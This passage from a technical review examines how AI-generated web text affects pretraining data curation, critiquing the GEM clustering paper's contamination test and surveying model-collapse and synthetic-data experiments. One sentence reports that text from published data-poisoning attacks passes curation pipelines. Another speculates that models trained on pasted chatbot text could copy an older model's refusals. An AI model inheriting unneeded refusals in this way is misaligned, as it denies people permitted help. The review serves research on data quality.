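However, an even spread is too strict a standard, because some subjects are naturally more common than others. *Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced the WebOrganizer categories, lists entertainment as 8.1% of its web corpus and politics as 7.9%, or 16% together. Cosmopedia may be more uneven, because textbooks and stories contain little about sports results or website settings. The 37.5% is still high, but some of it could reflect subject matter.

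Another way to judge the result is to calculate how many equal-sized groups would have the same entropy. If k-means divided 37.5% of the synthetic text equally between two groups and the rest equally among the other 22, the entropy would match that of about 17 equal-sized groups. Any less even division of the rest would lower that number, so the result could describe anything from moderate unevenness to severe collapse.

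The paper doesn't give the mixing ratio, which would narrow this down. If Cosmopedia made up half of the mixture, the two groups would contain at least 18.75% of all documents. If it made up 5%, the Cosmopedia text in those groups would be less than 2% of all documents, so the groups could be very large only if they also contained many human-written pages.

The number of human-written pages in those groups matters more for curation than the percentage of Cosmopedia. Suppose a mixture contains 900,000 human-written and 100,000 synthetic documents. These two outcomes would both give the 37.5% figure:

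| Contents of the two groups | Synthetic documents | Human-written documents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text mostly separate | 37,500 | 2,500 |
| Human-written text absorbed | 37,500 | 300,000 |

In the first case, k-means has usefully separated much of the synthetic text from nearly all the human text. In the second, two groups contain a third of the human-written pages. Even then, those two groups might have been just as large before anyone added Cosmopedia, so a fair comparison requires running k-means on the web data alone.

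The test also lacks a control with human-written text. Adding the same number of human-written textbook chapters and stories on Cosmopedia's topics might have filled the same two groups, so the result doesn't show that AI authorship was the cause.

The paper gives no corresponding percentage for GEM and reports only that the groups stayed balanced "without global collapse". It also gives no results on the same mixture for spherical k-means or for GEM without the penalty. GEM adapts each group's concentration, so it might have handled dense text even if the penalty had no effect.

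Finally, the team did not report training a model on the contaminated mixture, so the test cannot show whether the k-means groups would have led to worse mixing weights or a worse model.

### What equal groups could do to real subjects

A strong penalty could split large subjects and merge small ones. With 24 equal groups, each would hold about 4.2% of documents. Entertainment, at 8.1% of the WebOrganizer corpus, would fill nearly two groups. Art and design, at 2.4%, would share a group with another subject.

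Some of the 24 topic groups in *GEM* may be single subjects that the method divided, though the distinctions may also be sensible. One pair is labelled "Consumer Services and Products" and "Consumer Product Design and Retail". Another pair covers local news and local government, and a third covers advances in manufacturing and industrial automation.

The groups may not be equal in size. One is labeled "Online Slot Gaming", and if all groups were the same size, about 4% of a carefully filtered corpus would be about slot machines. Either the sizes differ considerably, or this group also contains pages on other subjects.

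Splitting a subject into two groups need not do much harm, because a mixing algorithm can give both groups the same weight. Merging subjects is worse, because the algorithm can no longer increase the share of art pages, for example, without also increasing the share of the other pages in their group.

If AI-generated text made up 30% of a mixture and filled one dense region, the method would have to split that region among at least eight of its 24 equal groups, since seven can hold only 29.2% of the mixture. At most 16 groups would then contain only other text. Equal group sizes alone are therefore poor evidence that the method has preserved distinctions among human-written pages.

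GEM's rule for choosing typical examples could also favour synthetic pages. The paper calls it the Geometric Influence Score:

GISₖ(xᵢ) = log(γᵢₖ + ε) + log fᵢₖ + β log(ρₖ(xᵢ) + ε)

The first term is high for a document that clearly belongs to group k, and the second is high for one near the group's mean direction. In the third term, ρₖ(xᵢ) is the document's average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the group, β sets the weight of this density term, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A language model then uses the highest-scoring documents to name the group.

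Suppose synthetic pages have an average similarity of 0.95 to their nearest neighbours, and human-written pages have 0.80. If β is 1, the density term gives synthetic pages an advantage of log(0.95/0.80), or 0.17. With a concentration of 900, a human-written page needs to be only 0.0002 closer to the mean direction to offset this. The density term would therefore matter little unless β were in the hundreds, and the paper doesn't report the value of β.

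The second term may be the bigger risk. Many similar synthetic pages pull the group's mean direction towards themselves, so the pages closest to that mean are more likely to be synthetic. The language model would then name the group after the synthetic pages, even if human-written pages made up a large minority.

In a test with 720 documents, accuracy was 84.17% with labels based on the full score and 81.67% when the team chose examples only by closeness to the mean direction. The difference is 18 documents and may be partly due to chance. If it is real, the density term probably has more influence than it would with a β of 1.

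This preference could also affect how the classifier sorts the whole corpus. One appendix describes training it on the highest-scoring documents from each group, but another describes training it on 5,000 randomly chosen documents per group. If the team used the highest-scoring documents, the classifier could learn the vocabulary of each group's densest text.

### GEM's benchmark results

The main experiments in *GEM* used ordinary filtered web data, without Cosmopedia. The team trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over three types of benchmark: science questions, common sense, and logic and language.

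| Grouping method | DoReMi | Perf | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 39.94 | 41.04 | 40.72 |
| Spherical k-means | 42.77 | 42.78 | 40.63 |
| WebOrganizer, by format | 42.79 | 44.25 | 40.77 |
| GEM | 43.95 | 44.79 | 41.45 |

DoReMi and RegMix are the mixing algorithms described earlier. Perf increases the share of one group at a time by 30% and measures the effect on a small model. It then raises the shares of the two most helpful groups by 40% and the next two by 20%, and divides the remaining training data equally among the other groups.

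GEM had the highest average with all three algorithms. With DoReMi, it beat k-means by 4.01 points, but spherical k-means also beat k-means by 2.83. GEM led the next-best method by 1.16 points with DoReMi, 0.54 with Perf and 0.68 with RegMix.

The penalty accounts for a modest part of GEM's score. With Perf, the average was 43.68 without the penalty, 43.70 with λ at 1,000, 44.79 at 5,000 and 44.05 at 10,000. This pattern could come from a real benefit of balance or from random differences between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs that could be used to estimate the size of those differences.

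Some of the benchmarks are also uninformative for models this small. On ARC-Challenge, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande, every listed DoReMi model scored within about four points of random guessing. The clearest gain was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, where GEM scored 37.4, k-means scored 26.2, and guessing would score about 25.

The evidence for GEM as a general way to organise web data is stronger. The team trained 256 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a predictor to most of the results. The predictor ranked the remaining mixtures more accurately when GEM had defined the groups than when k-means or WebOrganizer had. Better predictions should make the search for good mixture weights more reliable.

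None of these experiments tests contamination. The team estimates that less than 0.5% of the web data was likely AI-generated, so the benchmark gains must come almost entirely from how GEM groups other text.

### Other tests with known amounts of synthetic text

Controlled tests of detection and search have used more careful designs, but they address different questions. In the main SynthSentry test, Myakala and colleagues built collections at six levels of contamination. They also tested whether the score still worked on text from a model family not used to compute it. Measured accuracy rose slightly for two families and fell from 0.972 to 0.892 for the third, where 0.5 is chance. With only 12 human-written and 12 generated documents per test, these changes are no larger than the random variation between runs.

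The team's attempt to measure the effect on a trained model failed because they trained for the same 40 steps however many documents remained. Even with the most contaminated collection, the model was trained on the eight test facts often enough to memorise them. The team recommends fixing the total amount of training text and using a more gradual measure than whether answers are right or wrong.

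*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) increases the share of synthetic text in controlled steps. The experimenters collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions. A language model then wrote 20 more articles per question by combining randomly chosen pages from the original ten. Adding one article per question in each of 20 rounds raises the synthetic share from 9% after the first round to 67% after the last. Because the articles draw on the original pages, subject matter stays roughly constant as the synthetic share rises, which the Cosmopedia test did not ensure.

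Adding synthetic text also makes a collection larger, and the effect of size can be mistaken for harm from contamination. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) added synthetic patents to 13,667 real ones, and the score for how well a search system ranked relevant documents fell by 25% to 37%. When synthetic patents replaced real ones, so that the total stayed the same, the score fell by 14% with fully synthetic patents and 7% with paraphrased ones. The replacement test is also flawed because some of the removed patents were correct answers to the searches.

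Realistic text of mixed authorship is harder to produce. *DetectRL* (2024), a benchmark for detectors, randomly replaces a quarter of the sentences in a generated text with sentences from a human-written one. The result is often incoherent, so its embedding may differ from that of a page someone actually edited. *LLMTrace* (2025) provides labelled human, AI and mixed texts in English and Russian, with about 1,600 mixed texts per subject area, which is enough to test a detector but too few to simulate a web crawl.

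*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested reproduced curation pipelines on text from published poisoning attacks, which aim to corrupt a model through its training data. It found that this text passed the pipelines about as often as comparable clean text.

### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with three million human-written pages from crawls before 2022. Visokay and colleagues point out that researchers can use Common Crawl's index to select pages with known probabilities, so the sample could represent the whole crawl. Two million of the pages would stay in every version of the collection, so researchers would always compare the same pages. They would replace some of the other million with synthetic text, which would keep the total constant.

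Three doses would cover the range of current estimates. Replacing 15,000 pages gives the 0.5% in *GEM*, replacing 720,000 gives the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web, and replacing 150,000 gives an intermediate 5%. At each dose, researchers would compare several kinds of replacement:

| Replacement for each removed page | Effect it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Another human-written page on the same subject | Normal variation from changing pages |
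| A new page on the subject from one of several current models | AI-generated text in general |
| A new page from a single model | Reliance on one model, as in Cosmopedia |
| A human-made template page with equally similar neighbours | Repetition without AI authorship |
| The original page after a chatbot has polished it | AI editing |

The models would receive only the title and a short description of each removed page. Each kind of generated text would require 720,000 pages of 800 tokens each, or 576 million tokens. At Cosmopedia's generation rate, this would take about 230 H100 hours per kind.

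Researchers should then run the pages through a documented set of filters, such as the one Penedo and colleagues describe for FineWeb. They should record how many pages of each kind remain after each step, especially after quality classifiers like those in *GneissWeb*, one of which was trained on synthetic examples of good text. They should also cluster the unfiltered mixture, because filtering changes the share of synthetic text.

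The stress tests would group every version with k-means, spherical k-means, GEM without its penalty and GEM with a clearly stated penalty. Trying both 24 and 1,000 groups would show whether using more groups protects human-written subjects. Reporting each group's concentration would also help, because a dense synthetic group might have a much higher value than the 814 to 953 range found with 24 groups in *GEM*'s web data.

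The main outcome would be how the grouping of the two million fixed pages changes. Researchers could count the pairs of pages that share a group in the clean version but not in the contaminated one. They would also count pairs that share a group only after contamination, because a giant group that absorbs several subjects creates many new pairs but may split few old ones.

Some pairs will change because k-means started from different averages. If two runs on clean text disagree about 20% of pairs, 22% disagreement after contamination means little, while 45% would be strong evidence of distortion. Ten runs per version would show the normal range.

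Because the embedding model may respond to chatbot style, a second check should not depend on embeddings. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) has a language model sort small random batches of documents by content. Researchers could use the same approach to check whether pages grouped together share a subject.

The last stage would train models, and it has to separate the effect of distorted groups from the effect of reading AI-generated text. Four conditions would do this:

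| | AI-generated pages removed before training | AI-generated pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups formed from human-written text only** | Baseline | Effect of the text |
| **Groups formed from the contaminated mixture** | Effect of the distorted groups | Combined effect |

In the lower-left condition, the AI-generated pages influence the groups and the mixing weights, but the model never trains on them, so any reliable difference from the baseline must come from curation. All models would train on the same number of tokens. Researchers would measure how well they predict unseen human text on each subject, because an average could hide damage to a small subject.

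This stage needs 50 models for each clustering method and type of AI-generated text, with three doses, five training runs per condition and a baseline shared across doses. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on natural, synthetic and mixed data for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, using over 100,000 processor hours. At about 100 hours per model, 50 models would take roughly 5,000 processor hours.

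If the 0.5% dose of synthetic text moved no more pages between groups than rerunning k-means from a new starting point does, a corpus as clean as GEM's would not need GEM's penalty as a defence. If the 24% dose rearranged the groups but models in the lower-left condition still matched the baseline, developers would have little reason to worry about the distortion.

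## Whether the contamination harms the trained model

AI-generated text could harm a model that trains on it even if it leaves every cluster intact. The best-known warning, model collapse, concerns models that train on one another's output for many generations. A developer with a recent crawl instead trains a model once, on a mixture that is still mostly human writing. Most experiments study either repeated training on model output or synthetic text that someone produced on purpose.

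### How rare content disappears

Chance can remove rare content from a single sample, as in the earlier example of the red hats, and the risk grows over generations. Suppose two documents in a collection of 1,000 are about repairing an old kind of loom. A perfect model learns the exact frequencies and generates 1,000 new documents. The next model trains only on those, and so on. Each generation contains two loom documents on average, but chance moves the number up or down, and once it reaches zero the topic cannot return.

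The chance that looms have vanished as a topic is 14% after one generation, 54% after five and 71% after ten. A topic that starts with 50 documents has only about a 0.02% chance of vanishing within ten generations. Shumailov and colleagues show that a topic with an initial share of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, which is 99.8% for looms. In the other 0.2% of cases, looms become the only topic left.

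A lost topic could come back if each generation also trained on some of the original documents. With a random tenth of the original collection, each generation would have a 19% chance of including at least one of the two loom documents. If all the originals were kept, the topic could become rarer but would never vanish.

### The 2024 experiment

To test this on language models, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on a small set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then used those continuations to train the next generation of the model. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

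Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on real articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose clearly when later generations of the model saw no original text, but the damage was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

The generated text became less varied, with more of it highly predictable to the original model. Some later passages also contained errors that the original model would never have produced.

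The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny, and every generation started from an existing model instead of learning from scratch. The text was generated with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording even without sampling error. The decline also levelled off. In an earlier version of the paper, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, perplexity rose, then fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

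### Replacing human text or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of building each new training set. The first replaces all earlier data with the latest model's output. The second adds that output to the original data and the output of every earlier model.

The researchers trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, the error on the original stories rose with each generation. The error stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data instead. Because adding data also makes the training set larger, they ran a control in which the training sets grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which showed that both the original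 data and the amount of text mattered.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T examples, and σ² is the random noise in the answers. After n generations, the expected errors are:

Replacement: E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Accumulation: E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each new batch is added to the earlier data, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch's. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's squared error. After ten generations, it is 1.55 times the first generation's, compared with 10 times if each batch replaces the previous one.

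In this model, accumulated synthetic text does limited harm and does not cause runaway decline, but it also adds no new information. If all ten batches had been human data, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of its first value.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion. They study a single round of training in which a fraction p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule. When the n examples greatly outnumber the d inputs, the error is approximately:

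E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the true one. A regression that cannot distinguish the two sources learns a weighted average of their rules, which differs from the true rule by a fraction p of the gap between them. Squaring that difference gives p²c². More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

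Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even a synthetic share of 1% can have this effect, but the size of the effect depends strongly on the share. If σ² and c² are both 1, a share of 25% sets a floor of 0.0625, which the first term reaches at 16 examples per input. A share of 1% sets a floor of 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at 10,000 examples per input. A small share therefore limits only very large training runs.

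### Why both results can be right

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as one training set grows. In the accumulation model, larger batches make each generation's model more accurate, so its output moves closer to the truth, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* holds the mismatch c² fixed however much data there is.

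Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called the increase collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau in the same graph as evidence against collapse.

The regression in *Strong Model Collapse* also has no inputs that distinguish real examples from synthetic ones. A language model has the preceding text, which can indicate the source, as when a page opens like a chatbot article. The model could therefore learn both styles without averaging them. This could plausibly lower the floor in practice, but it would not help with false statements in pages that look human-written.

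The paper also counts as synthetic any data that differs from the test data, which would include human-written advertising if the test data were an encyclopedia. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large, sufficiently trained models benefit from such nominally poor web text, which one would not expect from the regression formula.

The language experiments in both papers share a weakness because language models wrote the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and Mixtral wrote the "real" stories in *Strong Model Collapse*. The experiments therefore measure how well small models preserve the writing of larger ones. In the Mixtral test, a 124-million-parameter model improved more slowly with additional training data when a larger share of its data was synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues expect a plateau to follow, but the experiment did not reach one.

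A more recent theoretical paper, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), finds that models trained recursively on a mix of human and synthetic text can keep improving as long as each round includes enough good new human writing. It treats every document as either human or synthetic and leaves text of mixed authorship to future work.

### Pretraining with a known share of synthetic text

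Three studies trained models from scratch on mixtures with known proportions of synthetic text, which is closer to a developer's situation. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) mixed Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset, into Dolma, a filtered corpus of mostly human text. Kang and colleagues mixed ordinary crawl text with either rephrased web pages or newly written textbook chapters. Niklaus and colleagues mixed selected web pages with pages that a small model had rewritten.

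| Study | Model and training data | Synthetic text | Synthetic share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 124 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | Cosmopedia | None to all | Worse on human text as the share rose |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters, up to 200 billion tokens | Rephrased web pages | 33% and 67% | Better than crawl text alone |
| Kang and colleagues | The same | Textbook chapters | 33% | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
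| Kang and colleagues | The same | Textbook chapters | 67% | Worse than crawl text alone |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | Pages rewritten in structured formats | 10% to 90% | Better at every share, best at 60% to 80% |

Zhu and colleagues found that the damage varied with the kind of text the model was tested on. Replacing all the human training text with synthetic text raised perplexity from 24 to 46 on Wikipedia and from 31 to 130 on proceedings of the European Parliament, but only from 15 to 24 on biomedical papers. The mixture with the least synthetic text did far less harm, raising perplexity from 26.8 to 27.8 on a sample of ordinary web pages.

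Kang and colleagues measured their models' prediction error on 15 collections of English text. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rephrased pages needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same error as a model trained on the crawl alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than the crawl, and textbook text alone was clearly worse. They estimated the best share of rephrased text at about 30%, though their finest search tested nothing between 20% and 50%.

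For textbook text, the best share was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. The benefit of a one-third share also seemed to shrink as models grew, which is a reason for caution about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

These studies disagree partly because the synthetic text replaced text of different quality, and the same synthetic document can improve one corpus and worsen another. Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered crawl, so a clear synthetic textbook chapter often replaced a poor web page. Zhu and colleagues replaced filtered text with synthetic text.

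The choice of test also affects the results. Much of the gain Niklaus and colleagues found came from reading comprehension tests. Pages rewritten as tables, each followed by a question and answer, raised the score on one such test by 18.72 points. They warn that some of this gain may come from practice with the test's format rather than from better general training. Kang and colleagues found gains from rephrased text without using question-and-answer benchmarks, so practice with the format cannot explain all of the benefit.

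### Why deliberate rewriting is different

Experimenters who produce synthetic text on purpose can discard methods that fail. Niklaus and colleagues built their final corpus only from the four formats that beat the best ordinary web corpus. Commercial results come from similar selection. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data company DatologyAI reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its synthetic mixture reached the performance of a model trained on RedPajama, an older web corpus, up to 7.7 times as fast.

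Rewriting also bases the new text on the original page, and it can make useful but badly written information easier to learn. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web corpus with rewritten versions of low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

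A chatbot-written article on a shopping site may have no such source. Its publisher wanted visitors or sales and may have accepted the first draft without checking it. Nobody controlled how many similar articles appeared on other sites. For these reasons, unselected web text is less likely to be good training data than FinePhrase, the corpus produced by Niklaus and colleagues.

AI-generated web text can, however, be better training data than the text used in laboratory experiments, because people edit and select it. The employee who tidied up the kettle guide may have added a fact that no model knew, such as which part of a new kettle is damaged by vinegar. People also leave some bad drafts unpublished. Purely recursive experiments exclude this outside information.

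### Tests with AI-generated text from the web

Hugging Face came closest to testing the effect of real contamination. It trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. The newest crawls gave unusually good results even though phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in them. The team concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, but doubted whether this would hold for much larger training runs.

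This is useful evidence against sudden collapse, but it cannot isolate the effect of AI-generated text because the crawls also differed in their websites, subjects and possibly overlap with the benchmarks. The newest crawl dated from early 2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 7% of eligible pages contained AI-generated text then, less than a third of the current share. A later Hugging Face post about FinePhrase describes the result as "no degradation", which is a stronger claim than a comparison between different crawls can support.

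### Removing or down-weighting the text

Direct evidence on whether removing contaminated data helps the model is very weak. In a small pruning experiment by Myakala and colleagues, the contaminated data had not reduced the model's recall, so there was no lost recall for pruning to restore.

As a milder remedy, Zhu and colleagues trained a 237-million-parameter model on only the Cosmopedia documents whose words and word pairs most resembled human text. It did about as well as a model trained on unselected Cosmopedia. The selection did not restore the variety that the whole collection lacked.

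*Strong Model Collapse* finds that giving synthetic examples a lower weight does not remove the floor unless the weight approaches zero. The formula also gives the effect of deleting documents. Suppose 24% of documents are AI-generated and a curator deletes everything flagged by a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. This removes about 21% of the documents, and 8.5% of those left are AI-generated. The floor falls from 0.058c² to 0.007c², but the formula's first term rises by 26% because less data remains.

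Deleting suspected AI-generated pages would therefore help when a developer has more text than the training run can use, but when text is scarce, the loss of data could outweigh the benefit. This calculation assumes that the deleted pages are otherwise typical, but detectors remove some kinds of human writing more than others.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a developer can delete documents this way without making the model much less capable. The experiment used keywords to remove documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents from the same corpus. The models' scores on capability benchmarks stayed comparable. The removed documents were about AI but not necessarily written by it, so the experiment doesn't show that removing AI-generated text helps.

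### Harms that average scores can miss

*Alignment Pretraining* also shows why ordinary benchmarks are not enough. It found that descriptions of AI systems in the training data affect how the trained model behaves, even though capability scores barely differed. AI-generated pages could have a related effect if they contain chatbots' descriptions of themselves. One phrase Hugging Face counted was "as a large language model", which people sometimes paste onto web pages by accident. A new model could learn from such pages to describe itself as an older model or to copy the older model's refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* did not test this effect, and later training might correct it.

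The loss of variety is better documented. Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of individual documents, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Human documents ranged from 1 to more than 100, while almost all documents in the synthetic dataset Cosmopedia fell below 14. Certain word pairs were also much more frequent in Cosmopedia than in human text. When such text makes up a large share of the training data, the model has fewer examples of unusual writing to learn from, regardless of its average score.

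In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the structured formats raised the overall average but lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Training on the table format gave a HellaSwag score of 7.66, compared with 9.25 for the best ordinary web corpus. Adding original web pages to purely synthetic data recovered much of this ability.

Uniform text can also be worse training data than varied text, even when each document looks better. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to turn pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word, a pattern they call template collapse. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of a smaller sample, yet its more varied output trained better models. Websites that use one chatbot with one prompt could also produce template collapse.

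Adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing it, does not fully preserve the variety of a model's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on faces, adding each generation's output to the original photographs. The later models still produced different kinds of faces but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. The error rose only slowly, so the average error alone would have made this loss look small.

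Errors may spread more easily than the average error rate would lead one to expect, because copies of one chatbot make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 pages state how long to soak a kettle, and 240 are AI-generated. If 10% of the 760 human-written pages are wrong, each in a different way, there are 76 mistakes that each appear once. If 20% of the AI-generated pages give the same wrong answer, it appears 48 times. The correct answer is still far more common here, but it might not be for an obscure subject with few human-written pages. Kang and colleagues name such embedded misinformation as a risk but did not measure it.

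### A single run on a crawl that is one-quarter AI-generated

The experiments that replace the original data with generated text are the least applicable to real training, because a developer who uses a recent crawl still trains on mostly human pages. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping only a tenth of the original data was enough to prevent serious damage. The accumulation result, where generated text is added to the original data, is more applicable because old pages stay online and older crawls remain available. Training only on new articles would be closer to replacement, though about half of those articles would still be human-written.

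Of the mixtures tested, the 20% and 33% synthetic mixtures in Kang and colleagues' experiments are the closest to the AI-generated share of the web, which is a quarter of pages before filtering. Their results make a large drop in average performance unlikely, at least for models of up to a few billion parameters. The results do not show that web contamination helps, because the clearest gains came from rephrased text that the experimenters produced themselves. Some AI-generated web pages are also human drafts that a chatbot revised, whereas a model wrote all of the synthetic text in these experiments. After filtering, the AI-generated share of the tokens used in training may also be smaller or larger than a quarter.

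The error floor in *Strong Model Collapse* matters most for the largest runs, which have already made the easy gains from more data. How high it is depends on how much AI-generated web text differs from the text the developer cares about, and there is no reliable estimate of that difference. A single run on such a crawl would most likely show a small change in average scores, in either direction. Damage to rare knowledge and varied style is more likely, and a developer would need to test obscure facts and unusual writing to detect it.
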